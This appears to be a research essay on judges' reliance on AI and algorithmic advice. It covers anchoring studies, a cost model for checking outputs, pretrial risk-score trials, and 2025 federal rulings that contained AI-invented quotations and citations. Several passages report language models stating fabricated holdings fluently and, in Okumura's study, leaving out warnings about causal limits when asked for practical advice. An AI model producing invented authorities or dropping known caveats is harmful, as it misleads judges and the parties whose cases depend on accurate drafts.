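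Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) note in *Combined Anchoring* that many of the German experiments asked participants whether the anchor was too high or too low before they passed sentence. Real judges don't have to answer this question, and the effect can disappear when researchers leave it out. Imhoff and Nickolaus left it out when they gave 475 German law students a manslaughter case with a sentencing demand from each side. Both demands still affected the sentences, and their order made no difference.

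This suggests that a good opposing brief could offset a bad AI draft, which is mildly reassuring. But the data best fitted the idea that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence. If judges do the same, the average sentence may look balanced even though each defendant's sentence depends on which side his judge happened to follow.

The closest study to a test of wrong advice in real cases comes from Maryland, where calculation errors on sentencing forms produced wrong recommendations. These influenced the sentences that judges gave to actual defendants (Bushway, Owens and Piehl 2012, cited by Rachlinski and colleagues). People rather than an AI made the errors, but the study is better evidence of how judges respond to official recommendations than any experiment with dice.

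### Colleagues and overrides

A reviewer may also check less because someone else is supposed to be checking, but the evidence for this is thin. Students in Skitka's second experiment missed 31 per cent of unannounced events. If their mistakes had been independent, both members of a pair would have missed the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. Pairs did not do significantly better than students on their own, so the partners may have relied on each other, or their other tasks may have distracted them both at the same time.

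Disagreeing with a machine also tends to take more work than agreeing with it. A judge who accepts an AI draft can sign it, but one who rejects it has to write the ruling herself. She can blame the tool if she follows wrong advice, but if she overrides correct advice, the mistake is entirely hers. A rule that required written reasons only for overrides would make this imbalance worse. The extra work and blame plausibly discourage judges from overriding, but the anchoring experiments did not test this.

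Requiring reasons for every decision would be fairer, though it may not make judges more careful. Some psychologists have found that people who must explain their choices are less prone to anchoring. But when Rachlinski and colleagues asked judges to explain their damages awards, the irrelevant anchor still influenced the amounts. A judge can write good reasons for an award that she would have set much lower without the anchor.

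### When a check stops being worthwhile

The value of a check depends on how likely it is to prevent a loss. Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, c the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that the error would cause, and k the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile when

p × c × L > k

Suppose that an error causes a loss worth 600 minutes, and that a check takes four minutes and finds half of the errors.

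| Share of outputs that are wrong | Value of a check | Is a four-minute check worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 50 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 3 minutes | No |

When one output in 100 is wrong, the four-minute check is no longer worth the judge's time, although each remaining error does as much harm as before. A more accurate tool can therefore leave the parties no better off. In 1,000 outputs, a tool that is wrong once in 50 times makes 20 errors, and the judge's checks catch 10 of them. A tool that is wrong once in 100 times makes 10 errors, but she has stopped checking, which saves her 4,000 minutes and lets all 10 through. A tool that is wrong once in 80 times would be worse for the parties than the one that is wrong once in 50, because a check would be worth less than four minutes, so she would not check and 12 or 13 errors would get through.

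The rule also assumes that the judge counts the whole loss, but the party bears most of it. If an AI memo gives the wrong deadline and the judge dismisses a valid claim, the claimant loses the case, while the judge may lose only some time and a little reputation if a higher court reverses the decision. Suppose the judge bears 60 minutes of the 600-minute loss. Even when one output in 10 is wrong, a check is then worth only three minutes to the judge, who has a selfish reason to skip it. If correcting an error takes the judge another 20 minutes, the check is worth only two minutes.

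Few judges would weigh a mistake this way, and many check because they consider it their duty. The harm to a defendant who stays in jail also can't really be measured in minutes. The calculation is still useful because it identifies a pressure on even a conscientious judge with too many cases. It also suggests that she should spend more time checking when the stakes are higher. If an error would do ten times as much harm, checking a tool that is wrong once in 100 times is worth 30 minutes.

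### Why text is harder to check than a score

A judge may find a risk score hard to verify, but it is a single number that she can at least compare with her own estimate. An AI draft may contain dozens of statements about facts and law. If a draft makes 40 statements and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is wrong. A judge who has found the tool's individual statements reliable could badly underestimate how often a whole draft contains a mistake.

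The main difficulty with a summary is omissions. A judge who reads only the summary has almost no chance of catching one (c is close to zero), and going through the whole record raises the checking time, k, to roughly the time the tool saved. For Rodriguez's AI timelines, that could be an hour of a clerk's work. If missing one loses 600 minutes, even a perfect one-hour check is worthwhile only if more than one timeline in 10 has a serious omission.

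A draft gives the judge reasons as well as a result. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack found that a high sentencing demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily, which may be how the demand influenced the sentence. A draft that recommends a harsh sentence already contains such arguments, so the judge doesn't have to recall them. A judge who receives only a score has to find her own reasons for following it, and may notice that she can't. A judge who receives a draft can easily check whether its reasons are plausible and forget to ask whether there are better ones on the other side. The sentencing experiments used bare numbers, so this account of drafts is an inference from them.

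Finally, fluent prose gives no sign of error. A law clerk who is unsure of a point may say so or write hesitantly, but an LLM can state an invented holding as smoothly as a real one. Okumura argues that fluent explanations make AI advice seem more credible, and that because LLMs write in the same voice on every subject, people without specialist knowledge have little basis for judging the advice.

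Okumura tested whether LLMs mention the limits of their evidence. Four LLMs from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received descriptions of correlations that did not establish a cause, such as a link between a company's use of AI and its results. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, 92 to 100 per cent of each model's responses gave a proper warning about this limit. When it asked for practical advice, only 7 to 18 per cent did. Among 200 responses to requests for a recommendation or a rationale, just one included the warning. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider in terms of cause and effect, they gave the warning in 71 to 100 per cent of cases, so they had been capable of giving it earlier.

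Suppose a judge asks an LLM for a memo on whether to order a treatment programme, and it writes that people who finish the programme reoffend less. It may not mention that the people who finish might be those least likely to reoffend anyway. The judge can't take the missing warning as a sign that the evidence is sound. However, Okumura tested business scenarios, not legal ones, and measured what the models wrote rather than whether readers believed it.

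### Is it a bias to follow a usually accurate adviser?

Collins objects that much of this behaviour is sensible. Following an adviser that is usually right will sometimes lead to a mistake, but that doesn't make the decision to follow it biased. The problem is clear in an experiment that Rastogi and colleagues (2022) presented as evidence of anchoring.

Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, with a recommendation from an AI model. They told the workers that the model was 85 per cent accurate, and chose 15 practice cases that matched that figure. In the 36 test cases the model was only 58 per cent accurate, because the researchers had reversed eight of its predictions. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case. Those with 25 seconds were more likely to reject the reversed predictions, which suggests that time pressure makes people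 defer more. Collins points out that the result was barely significant and that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

In a second experiment, the workers were again told that the model was 85 per cent accurate, when the true figure was around 60. People working without the AI did better on the cases it got wrong, and Rastogi and colleagues attributed this to anchoring. But people with the AI did much better on the cases it got right, and overall accuracy was about the same. As Collins says, the workers could have avoided all harm from the wrong advice only by ignoring the AI completely. They had been told it was 85 per cent accurate and had seen it perform that well, so they had good reason to follow it.

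Collins thinks people usually rely on algorithms too little. He reanalysed data from a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in which some participants could change 10 of a model's forecasts. He found that their changes made the forecasts less accurate. This fits the evidence that a person working with AI tends to do worse than whichever of the two is better alone.

Collins is right about the online workers, but his objection doesn't cover every case. Relying on a tool can be reasonable when there is no better evidence. Skitka's students had better evidence, because they knew that the gauges were always right and the computer aid was not. However much they trusted the aid, they had no good reason to follow it over a gauge. The lawyers in the German experiment relied on dice rolls, which were no evidence of the right sentence.

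Suppose that 85 per cent of a tool's summaries are accurate, and that a judge finds a page of testimony that contradicts the summary she is using. Suppose also that such a page turns up in 60 per cent of cases with a wrong summary, but in only 6 per cent of cases with an accurate one, where the witness corrects himself later. Out of 1,000 summaries, 150 are wrong and 90 of those have a contradictory page, as do 51 of the 850 accurate ones. Her summary therefore has a 64 per cent chance of being wrong, and she would be making a mistake if she followed it because of the tool's good record. If the tool were 99 per cent accurate, the chance would be only about 9 per cent, and it might be reasonable to trust the summary, though she should still look for the witness's correction if she has time.

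To reason this way, a judge needs to know roughly how accurate the tool is. The online workers had an accuracy figure, though it was false, while the Los Angeles judges began testing Learned Hand without a published one. A judge in that position has to rely on the company's assurances and her own experience of the tool, which may include many outputs she never checked.

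## Do judges follow algorithmic risk scores?

Judges who see a risk score move slightly towards it, but they still override it often. Courts have used these scores for longer than any other machine-generated advice, so researchers can compare real decisions made with and without them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also concluded that the findings should calm fears of automation bias, but this is less certain, because a judge can override a tool in a quarter of her cases and still wrongly follow it in others.

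### From a score to a recommendation

Over 40 American jurisdictions have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. Judges receive it at the first hearing after an arrest, when they decide whether to release the defendant before trial and on what terms.

The tool uses the defendant's age and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. It gives the defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. Its designers appear to have estimated from past cases how well each fact predicted these outcomes, then rounded the weights to whole numbers so that staff could add them up.

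A second step turns these scores into advice. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a local framework combined the scores with state law, community policy and the county's resources to recommend either a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return, or cash bail, which the defendant must deposit before release (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Two counties could therefore make opposite recommendations about defendants with identical scores. A judge who overrides the recommendation may accept the prediction but disagree with the county about how much risk is acceptable.

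The predictions are also far from certain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of how well six pretrial tools, including the PSA, rank defendants by risk. When one defendant later got into trouble and another didn't, the tools ranked the first as riskier roughly 64 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A judge who never overrode the scores would therefore repeat many mistakes.

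### Agreement is not deference

A judge agrees with a score when her decision matches the recommendation. She defers to it only if she would have decided differently without it. If the PSA recommends a signature bond for a first-time shoplifter and the judge grants one, she has probably agreed without deferring, because she would have released him anyway.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether a judge deferred to a risk score or would have made the same decision without it. PBS Wisconsin reported on a Dane County hearing for a man who had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash and the defence wanted a signature bond. Asmus, who was deciding bail, called it "a close call" and said he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He may have granted the signature bond because of the assessment, or he may have been about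 to grant it anyway and mentioned the assessment as a further reason.

To measure deference, we need to know how often a judge's decisions match recommendations that she never saw. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in Dane County that provides this, which the researchers believe was the first real-world randomised trial of how risk scores affect judges. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for each case but gave the judge a printout only when the case number was even. Case numbers followed the order of arrival, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The judges in the trial were technically court commissioners, judicial officers who handle first hearings.

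*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later compared the decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The percentages below come from its counts.

| | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond when the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
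| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Signature bonds overall | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in about 70 per cent of cases when the judge hadn't seen them. Seeing them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that judges who saw the PSA followed it 70 per cent of the time, but that is the rate without the advice. The 5.6-point increase is the better measure of deference. Without the advice, the judge would have disagreed with the PSA in about 30 cases in 100, so seeing it removed just under a fifth of those disagreements.

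A court administrator who tracked only the overall release rate would miss even this much influence. The last row shows that the share of defendants who got signature bonds barely changed, because the advice led to more cash bail for some people and less for others. If the difference between the groups is real, about 28 of the 335 defendants for whom the judge saw a recommendation of cash bail got it because of the advice, and about 21 of the 613 with the opposite recommendation avoided cash bail because of it.

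In some of these cases, the tool may have influenced the judge indirectly, through the prosecutor. Griffin and colleagues report that the prosecution and defence also saw the PSA whenever the commissioner did. A prosecutor who sees a high score may ask for cash bail, and the judge may then follow the prosecutor. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, which found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on prosecutors' recommendations, although the judges claimed to weigh many factors.

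### Did the advice improve decisions?

More agreement between judges and risk scores would be welcome if it meant fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, or imposes cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second kind is hard to count because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

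Random assignment offers a way round this. On average, both groups contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people get a signature bond in one group, fewer of them must get unnecessary cash bail. So although neither group's error rate is known, the difference between them is:

change in error rate = change in A − change in B

In Imai and colleagues' raw counts, the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 22.4 per cent without the PSA and 21.3 per cent with it. The share who got a signature bond and did not commit a new crime rose from 52.4 to 53.1 per cent. Together, these changes reduced the error rate by about 1.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The same calculation for missed court dates gives a rise of 0.8 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjusted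 for differences between defendants, found no statistically significant change for any outcome.

They also estimated that the tool, deciding alone, would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did and made significantly more mistakes overall for violent crime. Llama 3, an older LLM given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge. A Dane County judge who deferred completely to the tool would therefore probably have made worse decisions.

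Judges may have more reason to follow a better algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), who trained a more sophisticated model on bail cases. Kleinberg's team found that judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk. In simulations, following the model could have cut either crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent. If those estimates are right, judges would have been wrong to resist that model as often as the Dane County judge resisted the PSA.

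Griffin and colleagues' final report on the trial, which covers all 30 months of random assignment, found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, signature bonds fell from 58 per cent of cases without the PSA to 45 per cent with it, while cash bail of $500 or less rose from 19 to 30 per cent. This effect is larger than the first-year average but may not be typical of other scores.

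These shifts had no measurable effect on crime, missed court dates, racial fairness or the number of days defendants spent in jail before trial. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the trial's finding a "null result", which is fair for those outcomes but not for the decisions, which did change. Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the outcomes didn't change as well: the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of people.

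### Kentucky, Virginia and fading effects

The trial covered only Dane County, and Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the portion Imai and colleagues analysed involved only one judge. Statewide studies cover many more judges, but they have to infer a tool's effect without random assignment.

Kentucky passed a law in 2011 that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the change. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits.

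In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool that identified low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found frequent overrides there too, and that the tool's influence shrank over time. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that if judges had always accepted the recommendations to divert, they would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. This estimate is tentative because it assumes that people in prison would, if released, have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score.

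The fading fits poorly with the theory that trust in a machine grows with each correct output. Judges may have complied while the reform was new and then lost interest, or they may have noticed the tools' mistakes. They are much more likely to notice when a tool was too lenient than when it was too harsh. A defendant who commits a crime after a lenient recommendation may come back to court, but nobody finds out that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Experience could therefore teach judges to distrust lenient advice without teaching them to distrust harsh advice.

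Taken together, the studies that compare courts before and after they adopt a tool suggest larger effects than the trial does, but they are less reliable. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, who cite this meta-analysis, call the reduction small, although it would lower a court's jailing rate from 50 per cent of defendants to about 39 per cent. However, more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A county that adopts a risk score often wants to jail fewer people anyway, and may change other policies at the same time.

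### What happens in controlled experiments

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 American online workers, most of whom said they had served on a jury, to predict whether 50 real defendants from Florida would reoffend within two years. The participants made a prediction after reading a short description of each defendant, then saw a computer program's prediction and could change their own. This let the researchers observe each change of mind directly. The participants knew that the program was right 68 per cent of the time. Judges in Wisconsin must likewise receive warnings about a similar tool, following the state Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis*.

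The participants agreed with the program 71.7 per cent of the time before they saw its prediction and 77.3 per cent afterwards. They changed 390 of their 5,150 predictions, 340 towards the program's answer and 50 away from it. The 5.6-point rise in agreement is the same as in Dane County. The exact match is luck, since the tasks and the people were different, but it makes the size of the Dane County effect more believable.

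Participants' accuracy rose only from 60.2 to 61.6 per cent, a net gain of about 70 correct predictions. Each of the 390 changes turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, so about 230 must have helped and about 160 must have hurt. Even if all 50 moves away from the program's advice were harmful, participants gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice at least about 110 times. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it occurred even though participants rarely changed their minds and would have done better by following the program every time.

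Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make people use the advice more. In one experiment, they told participants after each case whether the defendant had reoffended. This made no difference to how often people followed the program, even when most of its early predictions were wrong. That seems to conflict with the research on algorithm aversion, in which people avoided a model after seeing it make mistakes. But each group had only 20 participants, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

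Paying people for accuracy didn't make them follow the program more either, but paying them to agree with it roughly doubled the share of predictions they changed, from 7.6 per cent to 14 or 15 per cent. A court could get a similar result by criticising judges who depart from a score, without convincing any of them that the score is right.

Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* (2019) also found a modest benefit from risk scores. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who saw a score made better predictions than people who didn't, but still did considerably worse than the algorithm.

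These participants had no defendant in front of them and no career at stake, so their behaviour is only a rough guide to how judges behave. They also had no information that the program lacked, whereas judges at a first hearing have a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes hear from the defence about the defendant's job, family and home. This extra information gives judges better reasons to override a score, but also more irrelevant details that could distract them.

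### Who benefits from overrides

Judges can treat defendants with the same risk score unequally by overriding the recommendation for some and not others. *If you give a judge a risk score* (Albright, 2019) examined Kentucky's reform, which made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges overrode that default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants.

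Stevenson and Doleac found a similar pattern in Virginia. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status and employment predicted departures from the tool's advice, generally toward leniency. Race also predicted departures, but Black defendants got longer sentences. Judges may have been biased, or they may have responded to facts about the cases that are missing from the data.

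Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020) tested for bias more directly in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*. They gave more than 300 judges a hypothetical case and varied whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent, and whether the judges saw a risk assessment. Risk information made judges less likely to imprison the affluent defendant but more likely to imprison the poor one. The judges all read about the same offence, so unrecorded facts about the case can't explain the difference. Judges may have taken the score as a reason for leniency when the defendant seemed respectable and as a warning when he didn't. This resembles selective adherence, which appeared among the public but not among civil servants in the Dutch experiments on teachers.

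Green and Chen's participants also used the same advice about high-risk defendants differently depending on the defendant's race, although the advice made them less likely to wrongly predict reoffending for both Black and white defendants. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite Lawson and colleagues' (2024) systematic review of 21 articles, which found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently in practice. Lawson and colleagues considered few of the studies to be of good quality, so their finding is weak reassurance.

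In Dane County, Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences, but some signs that the PSA widened the gap between men and women, as it seemed to make the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards high-risk men. The wider gap could easily be chance, since only 400 of the 1,891 cases involved women. In the raw counts, cash bail became less common only for non-white women, falling from 17 of 81 cases without the PSA to 6 of 73 with it. For white women, the share stayed at about 21 per cent.

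### Good and bad overrides

Judges also differ in how well they choose when to override an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a court that assigned bail cases at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. A minority of the judges outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues tried to explain why some judges did better than others by collecting facts from case reports that the algorithm hadn't used, such as a defendant's address and any aggravating circumstances. The better judges used relevant facts and were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although this was a weak predictor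 of whether they would cause trouble.

With 62 judges, the differences are only suggestive, but they illustrate why counting overrides is a poor test of vigilance. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no evidence in Dane County that seeing the recommendations helped the judge recognize which ones to override.

### Why frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer reassurance about automation bias because judges often override risk scores, the scores have small average effects, and those effects faded in Virginia. These findings are good evidence that judges do not accept risk scores wholesale, but we can learn much less from them about the cases in which a judge changes her mind.

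Suppose a judge deciding 100 cases without seeing a tool's advice would differ from it in 30. She would be right in 18 of those cases and the tool in 12. If she sees the advice, she adopts the tool's recommendation in 6 of the 30, about the same proportion as in Dane County. If she is no better than chance at choosing which 6, she abandons an average of 3.6 correct decisions and 2.4 incorrect ones.

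| | Per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Overrides after seeing the advice | 24 |
| Correct decisions that she abandons | 3.6 |
| Mistakes that the advice corrects | 2.4 |
| Net loss of correct decisions | 1.2 |

When the tool contradicts a correct decision of hers, the judge gives way in 3.6 of 18 cases, an over-reliance rate of 20 per cent, although she overrides the tool in almost a quarter of all cases. Her accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points. A trial of the size that Imai and colleagues analysed could not detect this, since the margin of error on their raw counts was about 7 points. The Dane County results are therefore as compatible with this judge as with one who gives way only when the tool is right.

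An average can also hide the fact that a judge scrutinises one kind of recommendation and accepts another. She might override most recommendations of cash bail but accept nearly every recommendation of a signature bond, because she usually releases defendants. If the tool recommended a signature bond after missing a recent violent offence, she would be unlikely to notice, even if she often overrode it in other cases.

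### How an experiment can change what it measures

The Dane County estimate has a further weakness. The judge saw the PSA in only half of the cases, while most courts that adopt a tool use it in all of them. Raji and Liu argue that this could change how much a judge relies on it. She may ignore the scores to treat defendants consistently, since half of them have no score.

In their simplest model, a judge who disagrees with the tool follows it anyway with probability

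J = b + a × s

Here s is the share of the judge's earlier cases in which she saw a score, b is the share of disagreements in which she would follow the tool without that exposure, and a is how much full exposure adds to b. If b is 0.1 and a is 0.2, a judge who sees scores in half her cases follows the tool in 20 per cent of disagreements, and one who sees them in every case follows it in 30 per cent. With 30 disagreements in 100 cases, the trial would measure 6 changed decisions per 100, but a court that used the tool in every case would have 9.

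Raji and Liu's second model gives the opposite result. A judge may have a limited capacity to respond to high-risk warnings and give them less attention as they become more common. She would then respond less if every case came with a score, so the trial would overestimate her reliance. In a third model, she loses trust as she sees the tool make mistakes. The online workers who received feedback showed no such loss of trust, but judges may differ.

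The trial could also have underestimated the PSA's influence if the judge learned its patterns. After seeing a few hundred printouts, she might have begun to give more weight to missed court dates even in cases where she had no printout. Her decisions in the two groups would then have become more alike, which would have reduced the measured effect.

Imai and colleagues tested whether one case affected the next and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffles the order of cases but keeps the share of cases with a score at one half, so it can't detect an effect of that share. They propose assigning some judges to see scores in every case and others in none. This would measure the effect of a full rollout, but it would need many judges, because with only two or three the results would depend heavily on who they were.

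Raji and Liu also simulated several judges using the Dane County data. Changing how often each judge saw the scores changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behaved as the models assumed, so the results show how much the design could matter if the models are right, but not whether real judges behave that way.

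Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. If seeing the PSA makes judges more likely to follow it, agreement with it should have risen above 75.5 per cent after that date. But the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted courts and jails within three months, so any change would be difficult to attribute to the printouts.

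## What do rulings issued with AI errors show about how drafts are checked?

In summer 2025, two federal judges issued rulings that contained invented quotations and other AI errors. Both later explained in writing that an early draft had gone out before anyone reviewed it. In both cases, the losing side's lawyers found the errors. The two cases, and a few similar ones in state courts, are good evidence that unchecked AI text can reach the docket (the court's official record of a case) under a judge's name. They don't show how often this happens, and they reveal little about subtler errors, such as weighing evidence badly, which are much harder to spot than an invented case.

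### A student's research in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a pharmaceutical company. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on the decision, without permission and without telling anyone. His chambers banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had announced the ban only orally. Every draft was supposed to go through several levels of review, including cite-checking software. According to Neals, this one was docketed by mistake before that review, though he did not explain who docketed it or how.

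Three weeks later, a lawyer for CorMedix sent the court a list of errors. Senator Charles Grassley (2025), chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised them in a letter asking Neals for an explanation. The opinion attributed two quotations to the defendants that nobody had accused them of saying, and included others that do not appear in the decisions it cited. It also described courts as refusing to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

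At least some of these errors favored the side that won. Earlier refusals to dismiss would support another refusal, and an invented claim by CorMedix that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing" would help shareholders who say the company misled them. Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyer's letter, but he reached the same result in a new one on 19 August. The errors may never have affected the outcome, or he may have found it hard to abandon a result he had already announced. According to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, CorMedix's lawyer told the court that the company was not asking it to reconsider, so nobody tested this.

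A footnote in the August opinion acknowledges that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion". Neals quoted it to correct Grassley, who had complained that the August opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one. But the footnote doesn't mention AI or the errors, so readers can't learn from it why Neals withdrew the first opinion.

### Two failed checks in Mississippi

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate's chambers issued an order containing AI errors, then missed another error when they corrected it. On 20 July 2025, Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency ban on enforcing House Bill 1193. Teachers, parents and students had challenged this state law, which restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. Wingate (2025) later wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a drafting assistant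 to compile public information from the docket. Like Neals, he said that his chambers had docketed an early draft that skipped the usual review.

Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, lists the errors. The order named eleven plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants whom nobody had sued. It quoted the law as banning "critical race theory" and "institutional bias", phrases that do not appear in it, and cited declarations from four people who are not in the record. It also stated, without evidence, that three universities had already cancelled programmes because of the law. This error could have mattered most to the outcome, because plaintiffs seeking an emergency order must show that they face imminent harm.

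Anyone who compared the order with the complaint and the text of the law could have found several of these errors in minutes, so the difficulty of checking can't explain why they got through.

The state's lawyers reported the errors on 22 July. The next day Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, backdated to 20 July. The state asked him to restore the original to the docket and clarify what had happened, but he refused and called the mistakes "clerical". In a letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another of Wingate's cases, in which a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain under oath the nonexistent authorities cited in the lawyer's brief.

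The corrected order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision, which does not exist. Mississippi Today reported this in July 2025, and the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy repeated it on 30 July in *Federal Judge's Order "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025). In August, Wingate nevertheless incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law until the court decides the case. The appeals court later said the false citation was discovered at its own hearing, according to a passage quoted in *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) on the conservative site Hot Air. That hearing took place on 31 August 2026, thirteen months after the newspaper's report.

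Grassley did not list *Cousins* among the first order's errors. Wingate's chambers seem to have fixed the errors the state pointed out without looking for others. This resembles an omission error, except that the chambers relied on the state's lawyers rather than a machine to flag problems.

Wingate told the administrative office that a second clerk now independently reviews every draft, and that his staff print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, because staff would have found no such case on Westlaw. Only comparing the draft with the complaint and the statute could have revealed the invented plaintiffs and the misquoted law.

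### What the appeals court objected to

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, threw out the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and ordered that another judge take over the case. The court would probably have thrown out the injunction even if AI had not been used, though much of the coverage presented the decision as a punishment for using it.

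Some of the Fifth Circuit's criticisms of Wingate's ruling concern mistakes that a judge could make without a computer. The main legal objection, described in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026), concerned the test from the Supreme Court's *Moody* decision. The plaintiffs had to establish what the law covers and then show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Judge Jerry Smith wrote for the court that Wingate had brushed this test aside and simply assumed that books and programmes "on the chopping block" proved a violation. Smith also criticised him for accepting the plaintiffs' claims "with barely a glance at the arguments of the defendants" (The Legal 500, *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL*, 2026).

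The AI errors mattered more to the decision to replace Wingate. One of the court's tests for reassignment is whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views based on findings that turned out to be wrong. Smith noted that Wingate had deleted the invented facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. He thought embarrassment might tempt Wingate to prove that his first view had been right. This is similar to the worry about anchoring, except that the anchor would be the judge's own published ruling rather than the AI text behind it.

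Smith did not always distinguish between the two kinds of error. He wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law. Wingate had admitted only that a clerk used Perplexity to summarise the docket for the first order, and there is no direct evidence that an AI tool wrote the legal analysis in the injunction. However, a docket summary would not normally contain an invented appeals decision unless a party had cited it, so the clerk may also have used the tool for legal research.

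All three judges agreed to throw out the injunction and reassign the case. But Arrington reports that Judge Catharina Haynes joined only the last paragraph of the opinion, so she did not endorse Smith's criticism of Wingate.

At the hearing, one of the judges asked whether the court could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision (Brewer, 2026, *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, replied that "it's not as if AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*).

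McDuff may well be right, because Wingate ruled for the plaintiffs twice more after removing most of the invented material. But by then Wingate had publicly committed himself, so his later rulings are weak evidence of what he would have done if he had started with an accurate draft. The Fifth Circuit did not need to settle this question, because it had found the injunction legally defective and was sending the case to another judge.

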